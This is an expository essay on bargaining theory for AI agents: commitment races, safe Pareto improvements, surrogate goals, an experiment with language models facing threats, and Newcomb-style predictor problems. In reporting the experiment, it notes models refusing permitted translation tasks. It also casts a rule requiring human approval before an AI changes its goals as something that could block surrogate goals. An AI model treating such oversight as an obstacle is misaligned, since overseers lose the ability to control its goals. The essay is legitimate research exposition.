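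An agent can reduce the danger by deciding early not to think in detail about what its rivals might commit to until it has worked out a better way to bargain. Bullying also becomes less attractive if the agent expects to meet many others with defences against exploitation. Both should make races less common, but they do not guarantee that any two agents will make compatible demands.

### A delay before commitments bind

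A shared registry, such as a blockchain, could give agents time to notice a clash. It would record when each commitment arrived and make it binding only after a fixed period, say a minute, during which the agent could still withdraw.

Suppose A registers a demand for 8 dollars one second into the race, and B does the same a second later. Each then sends the registry a sealed final decision, which the registry opens only after that agent's minute is up. Only the later agent may make its decision depend on the other's, so B can write "withdraw unless A withdraws". If A keeps its demand, A gets 8 dollars and B gets 2. If each agent is equally likely to register first, each averages 5 dollars instead of 3.20.

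The seals prevent a second race, in which A and B would each hurry to prove that it would not withdraw. To discourage such early proof, the registry lets anyone who learns a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment.

A further rule would let the agents improve on a hasty result. Suppose that in Chicken the driver who goes straight gains 10 and the one who swerves into a hedge loses 20. The later driver could propose that both stop and that he pay the other 1 and admit defeat. The earlier driver would then gain 11, and the later one would lose 1 instead of 20. This works only if the earlier driver can make her withdrawal depend on his carrying out the new plan, which requires his permission.

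The registry still rewards speed, because the agent that registers first gets the 8. It also doesn't force the later agent to back down. B may keep its demand, either hoping A will withdraw or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents could also commit outside the registry, or pay a trusted intermediary to handle the sealed decision and vouch for it. The delay works only if nearly everyone uses the same registry and has no better way to commit.

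### Making conflict less costly

Another approach is to limit the damage if demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. In simulated conflict, for example, two parties bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

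A change that is better in every case is hard to find. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them 5 dollars each. Which is better depends on how they would have played. The usual solution is to replace the game with one that has the same structure but higher payoffs. This assumes that people play two games the same way if the games have the same structure and neither has an option that is always worse than another. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally.

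Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, build such a replacement for a game of Chicken. Player 2 has an extra option, Concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it, because swerving always gives player 2 a higher payoff. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| Choices | Original game | Replacement |
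|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the replacement, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices simultaneously. They have agreed in advance what each pair of choices commits them to do. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and receives 3 of the 8 from player 1. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve.

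Every payoff v in the original has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the players face the same incentives and no outcome is worse for either of them. The agreement still allows some real crashes to preserve these incentives, because both players would write "dare" more often if it were harmless.

Suppose the agents in the 10-dollar race agree that if both commit, each will get 2 dollars instead of nothing. Committing then earns as much as staying flexible against a committed rival (2 dollars) and more against a flexible one (8 dollars instead of 5), so both agents should always commit. Each gets 2 dollars, less than the 3.20 it averaged before the agreement. If both had kept committing 60% of the time, the agreement would have raised each agent's average to 3.92.

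No rescaling of payoffs can improve this race, even if the agents can pay each other. Every outcome except deadlock divides the full 10 dollars, so the payoffs of 8, 5 and 2 cannot change. A rescaling that leaves them unchanged must also leave deadlock at zero.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the agents sell an outsider a contract that pays 10 dollars if both commit. When both do, they cooperate to obtain the 10 dollars and hand it over, so each still gets nothing from the clash. An outsider who expects a clash 36% of the time would pay up to 3.60 dollars for the contract. If the agents split that price equally, each averages 5 dollars again, and their incentives do not change because they keep the price whatever happens. The outsider must have no influence on their choices, and the agents must not learn the price until they have made them.

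Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and found that allowing payments made safe improvements of this kind much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because each side could claim more of the gain.

### Agreeing on the improvement

The parties can therefore end up bargaining over the improvement itself. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem with programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting for their owners. One owner prefers the first slot and the other prefers the second. Each gets 3 from their preferred slot and 1 from either the other's preferred slot or a third slot. If each assistant insists on its owner's preferred slot, there is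 no meeting and both owners get 0.

A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful, it looks for a better outcome that both programs accept, such as the third slot. Otherwise it keeps to its plan. To make a match more likely, each program lists a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program.

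DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents have no reason to refuse a set of outcomes that guarantees each side at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each agent. The guarantee is most useful when conflict is worse than giving in completely, as a war may be. If two agents can divide 10 dollars in any way, each agent's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing, so the guarantee is no better than deadlock.

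The proof also assumes that each side is confident the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this one of the main open questions. An agent that offers to renegotiate may face higher demands, whether or not the other side accepts. One possible condition for ruling out such punishment is that an agent must demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart joins the renegotiation scheme. A stricter condition also requires this to be the amount the agent would have demanded had it known beforehand that the counterpart would not join. For example, an agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the looser condition, but fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that its counterpart would not join.

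### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob could give his AI agent an additional goal so that it cares as much about Alice burning 100 dollars as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

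Bob does not have to judge what deal would be fair, and Alice keeps all of her bargaining power. But she has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if the agent treats both threats exactly alike. Bob can fix this by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

It may also matter when an agent adopts a surrogate goal. An agent that already has one has something to lose from the new threat, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If it set its demands before adopting the goal, the other side might suspect that it had raised them because it expected any conflict to be harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that a developer could accidentally block the method, for example by forbidding an AI system ever to change its goals without human approval. If a conflict left no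 humans to ask, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

### Can language models adopt a surrogate goal?

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would respond to threats to burn money as they did to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an overpriced directory listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat that should not worry anyone.

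The researchers compared four methods.

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step method used separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation. The model that responded never saw any mention of surrogate goals.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model with extra training in translation.
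- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to give the same responses to surrogate threats as to ordinary ones, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

They usually sampled 20 responses to each scenario and compared how often the model gave in. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method did nearly as well, and the single prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

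A surrogate goal should not affect anything else the agent does, so the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models reasoned in writing and by more than 10 when they did not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The single prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these scores.

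These results favour the three-step method, but the researchers had to adjust the baseline first. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers added instructions to the prompts to correct this. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and they could only give in or refuse. In a real negotiation, an agent might answer a smear campaign with its own advertisements, and it is unclear what the matching response to burned money would be. The experiment shows that a model can treat the two threats alike, but because no opponent chose which threat to make, it does not show that a rival would believe this and choose the harmless one.

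## What changes when the other party is a fixed predictor with no utility function?

Unlike the bargainers discussed so far, a fixed predictor has nothing to gain or lose from the deal. It forecasts the agent's policy and acts on the forecast by a set rule. A shop's pricing program comes close to this if it estimates how a customer would respond to each price and then applies a formula. An agent can still benefit from fixing its policy early, but it can no longer reason about what the other side would prefer.

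The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. The agent knows this rule but not the prediction, and when it chooses, nobody can change the contents.

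### How accurate does the predictor have to be?

Let q be the probability that the forecast is right, and suppose it is the same for agents that take one box and agents that take both. An agent that takes one box gets q × 1,000,000 on average. An agent that takes both gets 1,000 for certain and the million only if the predictor was wrong, which comes to 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000,000. Taking one box therefore pays more when

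q > 0.5005.

If the small prize is s and the large one is L, taking one box has the higher average payoff when the predictor's accuracy is above 1/2 + s/(2L). Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that an accuracy above 55% is enough even if the large prize is only ten times the small one. With the usual prizes of 1,000 and 1,000,000 dollars and 90% accuracy, agents that take one box average 900,000 dollars and agents that take both average 101,000. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

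These averages compare groups of agents. Whether a particular agent would gain by changing its policy depends on whether the forecast would have changed too. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines a policy-maker who can impose a decision theory on a whole population. Suppose imposing a theory that takes both boxes, instead of one that takes a single box, raises the probability of an empty box by Δ. The population does better with the single-box theory if Δ is greater than s/L, which is 0.001 here. If the predictor reads the imposed theory correctly with probability q, then Δ is 2q − 1, and the threshold for q is again 0.5005.

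A predictor can be accurate without tracking policies in this way. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and such students nearly always take both boxes, so Cassandra leaves the opaque box empty. The contestant can work this out before choosing, and she would gain nothing by leaving the 1,000 dollars behind. A predictor that judged an AI agent by its developer's name would have the same limitation, but one that tested a copy of the agent would not. From here on, q is the probability that the predictor correctly reads the agent's own policy.

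### A rule in place of a best response

A Stackelberg leader chooses its commitment x to maximise

u(x, BR(x)),

where the best response BR(x) comes from the follower's payoffs. An agent facing a fixed predictor maximises

u(x, P(x)),

where P is the predictor's reaction function. If the predictor sometimes misreads the agent, P(x) is a set of possible responses with fixed probabilities, and the agent maximises its average payoff.

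*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) illustrates the leader's problem with a ranger who assigns patrols against poachers. The ranger must predict the poachers' response from what they stand to gain, which depends on where the elephants are. A ranger who misjudges where the elephants are may also mispredict what the poachers will do. An agent facing a fixed predictor doesn't have to estimate the other party's payoffs, but it must know the predictor's rule or learn it from experience.

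The leader's calculation hardly changes. According to *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), a leader can treat a known procedure for producing the follower's response as part of its environment, which leaves a single-agent optimisation problem. A best response is then one of many possible reaction functions. Knowing that the follower best-responds still helps the leader, because the leader can deduce how the follower would respond to a policy that nobody has tried.

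*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies the general case, in which an environment may react to the agent's policy in any way. In one example, a self-driving car switches at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which to expect. A trial under these conditions may show that careful driving is better. But once other drivers know that the cars are always careful, they may cut them off more often. These drivers may not be choosing a best response, since people reason poorly about rare disasters such as crashes and tend to rely on a simplified picture of the car's behavior.

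Bell and colleagues also show that the agent may have no best policy if the predictor's response changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the predictor knows the probability p that an agent will take only the opaque box, and fills that box only if p is above one half. The agent gets another 1,000 dollars each time it takes both boxes, so it wants p to be as low as possible while still above one half. It can come as close as it likes to an average of 1,000,500 dollars but never reach it. If the rule is "at least half" instead, the agent can choose exactly one half and average 1,000,500 dollars. Nozick avoided such cases by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random.

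Under a smoother rule, the predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent takes only that box. Each percentage point added to that probability gains the agent 10,000 dollars on average and costs it 10, so the agent should always take one box.

### What no longer applies

In the ultimatum game, a responder can threaten to refuse because refusal would cost the proposer money. A fixed predictor loses nothing when the agent refuses. The policy "reject any offer below 9 dollars" improves the offer only if the predictor's rule is to offer more when it forecasts that policy. Against a program that offers everyone 2 dollars, the policy earns nothing, so the agent should accept the 2 dollars.

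The predictor doesn't threaten the agent either. Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule when it leaves the box empty. It has no preferences that could tempt it to deviate, so the agent has no reason to ask whether the rule is credible.

Compensation stops working for the same reason. A Stackelberg leader can sometimes pay a follower to choose a different response, but no payment makes a full box more attractive to a party with no payoffs. In the Death in Damascus problem, which Bell and colleagues also analyse, a man dies if he is in the same city as Death tomorrow, and Death has already chosen a city by forecasting the man's policy. The man cannot pay Death to choose differently, and his best policy is to pick between the two cities with equal probability. This gives him an even chance of survival if Death can forecast the probabilities but not the draw.

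Ties also stop mattering, because a fixed predictor's rule already determines its response in every case. The distinction between strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria, which depends on how the follower breaks ties, therefore no longer matters either. If the rule gives an unfavourable response to the agent's policy, a small concession helps only if it produces a policy that the rule treats differently.

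Pareto efficiency between the two parties has no meaning here, because it compares outcomes by what each party gains, and the predictor gains nothing from any outcome. An agent that leaves with 1,000 dollars has missed a million, but the predictor has not gained it. Likewise, any money the agent fails to get in the 10-dollar game makes no difference to the predictor. The predictor's owner may care, however. If the owner rewrites the rule in response to how agents behave, the agent is dealing with a party that has payoffs, even though the rule stays fixed during any single deal.

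Settling on a policy before the forecast is still valuable, provided that the predictor can read the policy and the agent will keep to it. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) recounts the philosopher John Broome's example of a government with a similar problem. Expanding the money supply raises employment if the public does not expect it and causes inflation if the public does. Holding back causes a recession if the public expected an expansion, and otherwise changes nothing. Whatever the public expects, the government prefers to expand. But a public that understands this will expect it, and the result is inflation, which the government likes less than no change. The government would do better if it could commit to holding back before the public formed its expectations.

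### Both roles in the 10-dollar game

Suppose first that the agent makes the offer and a program responds by a set rule. If the program accepts 4 dollars or more, the agent offers 4 and keeps 6. It doesn't need to consider whether the program would really turn down 3 dollars. If the rule involves chance, the agent multiplies what it would keep by the probability of acceptance. For example, a program might accept 1 dollar with probability 0.2, 2 dollars with probability 0.4, and so on up to 5 dollars with probability 1. Offers of 1 to 5 dollars then earn the agent 1.80, 3.20, 4.20, 4.80 and 5.00 on average, so it offers 5.

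The rule may also use a forecast of the agent's policy. Suppose the program demands 8 dollars if it predicts that the agent would pay that much, and 2 dollars otherwise. If its forecasts are always right, an agent that would pay 8 keeps 2, and an agent that would never pay more than 2 keeps 8. The agent still has a plain optimisation problem, but it must compare whole policies instead of single offers.

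In the other role, the predictor offers the smallest whole number of dollars it expects the agent to accept, and the agent responds. This rule makes the agent the leader. We can compare two policies, "reject anything below 9" and "accept anything above zero", assuming the predictor reads the agent's policy correctly with probability q and otherwise mistakes it for the other one.

- An agent that rejects anything below 9 gets 9 dollars if the predictor reads it correctly. If not, the predictor offers 1 dollar, the agent refuses, and it gets nothing. Its average is 9q.
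- An agent that accepts anything gets 1 dollar if the predictor reads it correctly and 9 if not. Its average is q + 9(1 − q), or 9 − 8q.

Refusing low offers is the better policy when 9q is greater than 9 − 8q, or when q exceeds 9/17 (about 53%).

| Accuracy q | Reject below 9 | Accept anything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| 60% | 5.40 | 4.20 |
| 90% | 8.10 | 1.80 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 1.00 |

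A lower minimum requires a more accurate predictor, because the agent has less to gain by holding out. The accuracy threshold is 5/9 for a minimum of 5 dollars and 2/3 for a minimum of 2. The agent can also set a minimum above 9 without relying on a tie being broken in its favor. The predictor will offer 10 if it predicts the agent will accept nothing less, so "reject anything below 10" earns 10q, which beats 9q at every accuracy above zero.

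As in Newcomb's problem, the benefit of committing to a policy depends on how much that policy changes the forecast. Suppose a predictor offers 9 dollars to nine agents in ten, regardless of their policies, and 1 dollar to the rest. It appears 90% accurate when it faces agents that reject anything below 9 dollars, and those agents average 8.10 dollars. But agents that accept anything average 8.20 dollars, because they also take the 1-dollar offers.

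### The objection that the forecast is already made

Causal decision theorists object that the agent cannot affect a forecast that already exists. Whatever is in the opaque box, the agent gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Likewise, once the predictor has offered 1 dollar, the agent ends up a dollar poorer by refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes an act's efficacy (what it brings about) from its auspiciousness (how good a sign it is). Taking one box is a good sign that the million is there but has no effect on whether it is.

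The usual reply is to ask causal decision theorists why they aren't rich. In *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), the challenge is that the agent may know in advance that the rival theory, evidential decision theory, favours acts that bring a better return. Evidential decision theory judges an act by the results the agent would expect on learning that they had chosen it.

Causal theorists answer that the comparison is unfair. In *Riches and Rationality*, a woman who took both boxes tells one who took a single box, "you had more money in front of you". Schwarz compares the situation to a dinner at which guests who have endorsed causal theory choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed evidential theory choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this doesn't show that its theory is right, because the two groups faced different choices.

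Schwarz adds that followers of causal theory end up richer in a repeated bet on a baseball team. That case comes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, and *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* argues that it is subtly incoherent. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* considers a direct reversal of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people for choices that evidential theory calls irrational. Such a reversal is impossible, because convincingly announcing a reward for a choice makes that choice rational by evidential standards.

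Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and *Richness and rationality* argues that the appeal to riches cannot settle it. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the principle behind the standard causal argument for taking both boxes, that one should never choose an act when another would cause a better result in every possible state. They still recommend taking both, because they think a rational choice should aim at what is actually most valuable.

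The disagreement matters less to an owner who chooses an agent's policy before deploying it, because causal theorists also accept the value of committing in advance. The two sides still disagree about an agent that first considers the question after the forecast, or that is free to reconsider. Training can produce such an agent by accident. Bell and colleagues prove that if a common kind of learning program, which estimates the value of each action, settles on a fixed policy in Newcomb's problem, it will take both boxes. This is because, for any given policy, taking both earns more by the program's estimates.

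The best choice also depends on how the predictor makes its forecast. Neal recommends taking two boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns, as Cassandra does. But he argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts, and that a causal theorist who might be the simulation should then take one box. Cooper and colleagues make a similar argument. Neal considers this scenario fanciful for humans, but it is much easier to arrange for a software agent.

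### Can the predictor be a player after all?

Newcomb's problem does not need a second player. David Lewis (1979) reduces the predictor to a "potentially predictive process", such as running a replica of the agent, and this process may take place before, during or after the choice. Several game theorists have still tried to resolve the problem by giving the predictor payoffs or a strategy.

Weber gives the predictor the smallest possible stake, a loss whenever its prediction is wrong. The predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box, and the agent then chooses without seeing inside. The agent believes that with probability p the predictor can observe this choice and correct the contents, which it would do to avoid the loss. Taking one box therefore gains the agent p × 1,000,000 on average and costs it 1,000, so it is worthwhile if p is at least 0.001. Sjölander's threshold is the same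 because p, like Δ, measures how much the agent's choice affects the box's contents.

If the predictor knows p, it always predicts correctly in equilibrium. An agent that puts p below 0.001 takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But Newcomb's problem stipulates that nobody can change the boxes after the choice, so p should be zero, and Weber's agent takes both boxes. The model therefore gives a reason to take one box only to someone who doubts the stipulation.

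Weber observes that a machine correcting the box with probability p would produce the same result, but that nothing would explain why it did so. The predictor's payoffs make a practical difference only for some agents that like risk. Such an agent values an extra 1,000 dollars more if it already has a million. For some values of p, it would take one box if it thought the opaque box was empty and both if it thought the box was full. A predictor that cannot correct the contents is then wrong whether or not it fills the box. It could avoid this by threatening never to fill the box, but the threat is not credible, since the predictor would want to fill the box for an agent that took only the opaque box. A machine with a fixed rule never to fill the box would not have this credibility problem.

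Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, see taking one box in Newcomb's problem as a form of Stackelberg reasoning. An agent that takes both boxes treats the earlier move as fixed, as each firm treats its rival's output when the two choose simultaneously. An agent that takes one box considers how the earlier mover would have reacted to a forecast of the agent's choice. Fourny and colleagues call this "Stackelberg competition with the past", though they do not think the later choice causes the earlier one.

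They apply this idea to games in which both players reason this way and each knows that the other does. In one example, Peter decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. By backward induction, Mary would cheat, so Peter does not trust her. If Mary instead reasons that Peter would have foreseen her cheating and refused to trust her, she cooperates and both get 1.

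Fourny and colleagues prove that games of this kind have exactly one such equilibrium if no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes, and that no other outcome is better for both players. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends the approach to games in which the players choose simultaneously. But both results require payoffs for both players. Peter's reaction is a best response because he would lose by trusting a cheat. A fixed predictor may react in the same way, or it may follow an arbitrary rule, such as trusting everyone whose name begins with M.

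Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that people who disagree about whether to take one box or both are playing two different games. In the first, the agent chooses its probability of taking one box, and the predictor controls how the forecast depends on that choice. The agent's utility is then u(x, P(x)), where the forecast P(x) varies with the agent's policy x. In the second, the predictor controls the forecast itself and the agent chooses independently of it, so P is the same for every policy.

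The two games cannot both describe the same situation if the agent randomises. A predictor with 90% accuracy forecasts "both" for 90% of the agents that take both boxes and for 10% of those that take one. If choices were independent of forecasts, these two figures would be equal. The predictor's accuracy does not affect Wolpert and Benford's proof that the games conflict, as long as the predictor is better than chance. They conclude that accuracy is irrelevant, but it still affects what the agent should do. Even in the first game, taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if accuracy is above 50.05%.

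Neal objects that Wolpert and Benford's second game drops the defining feature of the problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. A causal theorist can agree that forecasts and choices are correlated and still say that the choice does not cause the forecast. The causal objection therefore does not depend on the assumption Wolpert and Benford attribute to it, though they do clarify what each side assumes about probabilities.

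### When the proposer wants the money

If a self-interested proposer and the fixed predictor both read the responder's policy perfectly, an updateless responder that rejects anything below 9 dollars gets 9 dollars from either, so the two may seem no different.

A payoff-maximizing proposer and a fixed predictor can behave differently once they can misread the responder. Suppose half of all responders hold out for 9 dollars, half accept anything, and the proposer reads each correctly with probability q. When the payoff-maximizing proposer reads a responder as holding out for 9, it can offer 9 and keep 1 dollar for certain. It can also offer 1 dollar, which is accepted only if the reading is wrong and so earns it 9(1 − q) on average. It therefore offers 9 only if q is above 8/9, or about 89%. The fixed predictor offers 9 on the same reading at any accuracy.

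At 80% accuracy, a responder that refuses anything below 9 dollars averages 7.20 dollars against the fixed predictor. It gets nothing from the self-interested proposer, who offers 1 dollar every time. The responder would have to lower its minimum to 8 dollars to get a better offer. At 60% accuracy, the highest minimum the proposer would meet is 6 dollars. The proposer's interest in its own share limits what the responder can demand, even though the proposer has made no commitment.

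An updateless responder also has to carry out its refusals. At 90% accuracy, both the fixed predictor and the self-interested proposer offer it 9 dollars when they predict its policy correctly and 1 dollar when they don't. Each time it refuses the 1 dollar, it loses that dollar without changing the offer. It refuses anyway because its policy averages 8.10 dollars, compared with 1.80 for accepting any offer.

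A self-interested proposer can start a commitment race, as Adam could with Becky in *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*. A fixed predictor never enters one, so an agent that knows its rule can hold out for the most the rule will give. But if the predictor's owner is losing money this way, the owner can switch to a rule that offers everyone 1 dollar, and the agent's best policy is then to accept.

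## Why can the better predictor get the smaller share?

An agent that faces a fixed predictor gains by choosing its policy before the forecast, but it can lose this gain if it is powerful enough to work out the forecast before choosing. The AI researcher Gary Drescher illustrated this with a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor.

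The predictor cannot run the agent's whole program, but it can reason about the agent in general terms. The agent will simulate the predictor and find out whether the opaque box is full. It will then treat the contents as fixed and take both boxes, since that earns it $1,000 more in either case. The predictor forecasts this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that can't run the simulation may still see the forecast as depending on its policy, in which case it takes only the opaque box and gets $1 million.

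A formal version replaces both parties with programs that search for mathematical proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its choices earns 1,001,000 dollars, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, and makes the first choice it finds a proof for. Suppose the agent can search without limit but has weak axioms, while the predictor has stronger axioms but can check only proofs up to a certain length. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes earns 1,001,000 dollars. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both earns 1,000 and finds no proof that either choice earns more. The predictor can prove that the agent takes both boxes either way, so it leaves the box empty.

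Now suppose the agent has the strong axioms and the limited search, while the predictor has the weak axioms and the unlimited search. The agent can no longer run the predictor's search, but it can prove that the predictor's conclusions are reliable. It deduces that the box will be full if it takes only that box, so it takes only that box and gets a million. One could reply that the first agent was right to take both boxes, because its weak axioms gave it no reason to trust the predictor's reasoning.

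### A game of writing numbers

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a demand game, in which both players name their shares at the same time. A human and an updateless AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. So he writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

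The rules do not favour the human. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is a Nash equilibrium, including 5 and 5. But once the human expects the agent to respond to whatever he writes, he is a Stackelberg leader. If he writes x, the agent's best response is 10 − x, so he picks the highest x that still leaves the agent something to gain. The agent becomes the follower because predicting the number has the same effect as seeing it. As a commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, the result would be the same if the human showed his number and left the room.

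The human knows the agent's reaction function and can reason from it as a leader would, while the agent knows the human's actual choice and reasons from that as a follower would. This order of reasoning has the same effect as the human committing first, even though neither player has signed anything or moved first.

Some commenters object that the human has only made a move, not a commitment. Others reply that the effect on the agent is the same, because it no longer has any reason to consider what it would do if the human wrote 5.

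The human can gain by asking for more even if the agent sometimes predicts wrongly. The same discussion includes a smaller game in which each player asks for 1 or 2 dollars out of 3. If the agent predicts the human's request correctly with probability p, the human gets 2p dollars on average by asking for 2 and always gets 1 by asking for 1, so he should ask for 2 whenever p is above one half. In the 10-dollar game, suppose the human chooses between 9 and 5, and the agent sometimes mistakes one for the other. Asking for 9 earns 9p dollars on average and asking for 5 always earns 5, so 9 is better if p is above 5/9, or about 56%.

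An updateless agent would turn down a 1-dollar offer in the ultimatum game if doing so improved the offer, but it gives in here. In Soares and Fallenstein's formal model, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a proof that some policy leads to each. It can prove that the human writes 9, so it finds no proof that any number earns it 2 dollars or more. The first proof it finds is that writing 1 earns it 1 dollar. An updateless agent sets aside what it observes when it chooses a policy, but this agent calculated the 9 instead of observing it, and it treats its own calculations as settled facts. A "logically updateless" agent would set those aside too, but how to build one without creating other problems is an open question.

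Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Vladimir Slepnev, who also wrote a formal model of "agent simulates predictor". A commenter on *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* could not find the game in the work Soares and Fallenstein cite. The commenter believes their own version came first. They also think Drescher's problem is a simplified form of this game, which would make Drescher's problem about bargaining from the start.

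### The 9-dollar rock

The human in this game hardly needs to think. If we replaced him with a rock that had "9 dollars" painted on it, an agent that best-responds would still write 1. Similarly, in Chicken, a car with a rock on its accelerator wins against any driver who would rather swerve than crash.

The rock example also supports an argument that no agent does best against every opponent. The argument starts from what any given agent X writes when it faces the rock.

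- If X always writes 1, consider the task of playing against X. The rock earns 9 dollars at this task. X itself averages at most 5 against its own copy, because the two copies are in the same position and have at most 10 dollars to share. The rock therefore does better than X.
- If X sometimes writes another number, it averages less than 1 dollar against the rock. An agent that always wrote 1 would do better.

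Every policy does worse than some alternative against some opponent, so this result doesn't show that the rock is a good policy. A rock gets nothing from another rock or from any other agent that refuses to give in. An owner choosing an agent needs to know which opponents it is likely to meet.

Another objection is that the rock cannot win because it has no preferences. One commenter in the discussion of the smaller game makes this argument and says the rock's advantage is having nothing to lose. Another commenter replies that a rock behaves exactly like a player who has the usual preferences but cannot act on them. A driver who panics or reacts too slowly could win at Chicken in the same way.

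The objection holds for rocks, but somebody may have painted the 9 on this one and be waiting to collect the 9 dollars. The agent is then bargaining with that person, who may have painted the 9 only because the agent was likely to give in.

### Would the demand have been 9 anyway?

A true rock is an opponent that would demand 9 dollars whatever the agent's policy. Other opponents forecast the agent's policy, then demand 9 if they expect it to yield and 5 if they expect it to refuse 9. Let r be the share of true rocks among the agent's opponents, and suppose the others forecast correctly.

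An agent that yields to every 9 it foresees will face a demand of 9 from everyone, so it always gets 1 dollar. An agent that writes 5 whatever it foresees gets nothing from the true rocks and 5 dollars from everyone else, or 5(1 − r) on average. Refusing is therefore better when

5(1 − r) > 1,

which means that r is below 0.8.

An agent that can tell the two kinds of opponent apart does even better. It yields to the true rocks and refuses a demand for 9 from anyone else, so it earns 5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r.

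| Share of true rocks | Always yield | Always refuse | Yield only to true rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.40 |

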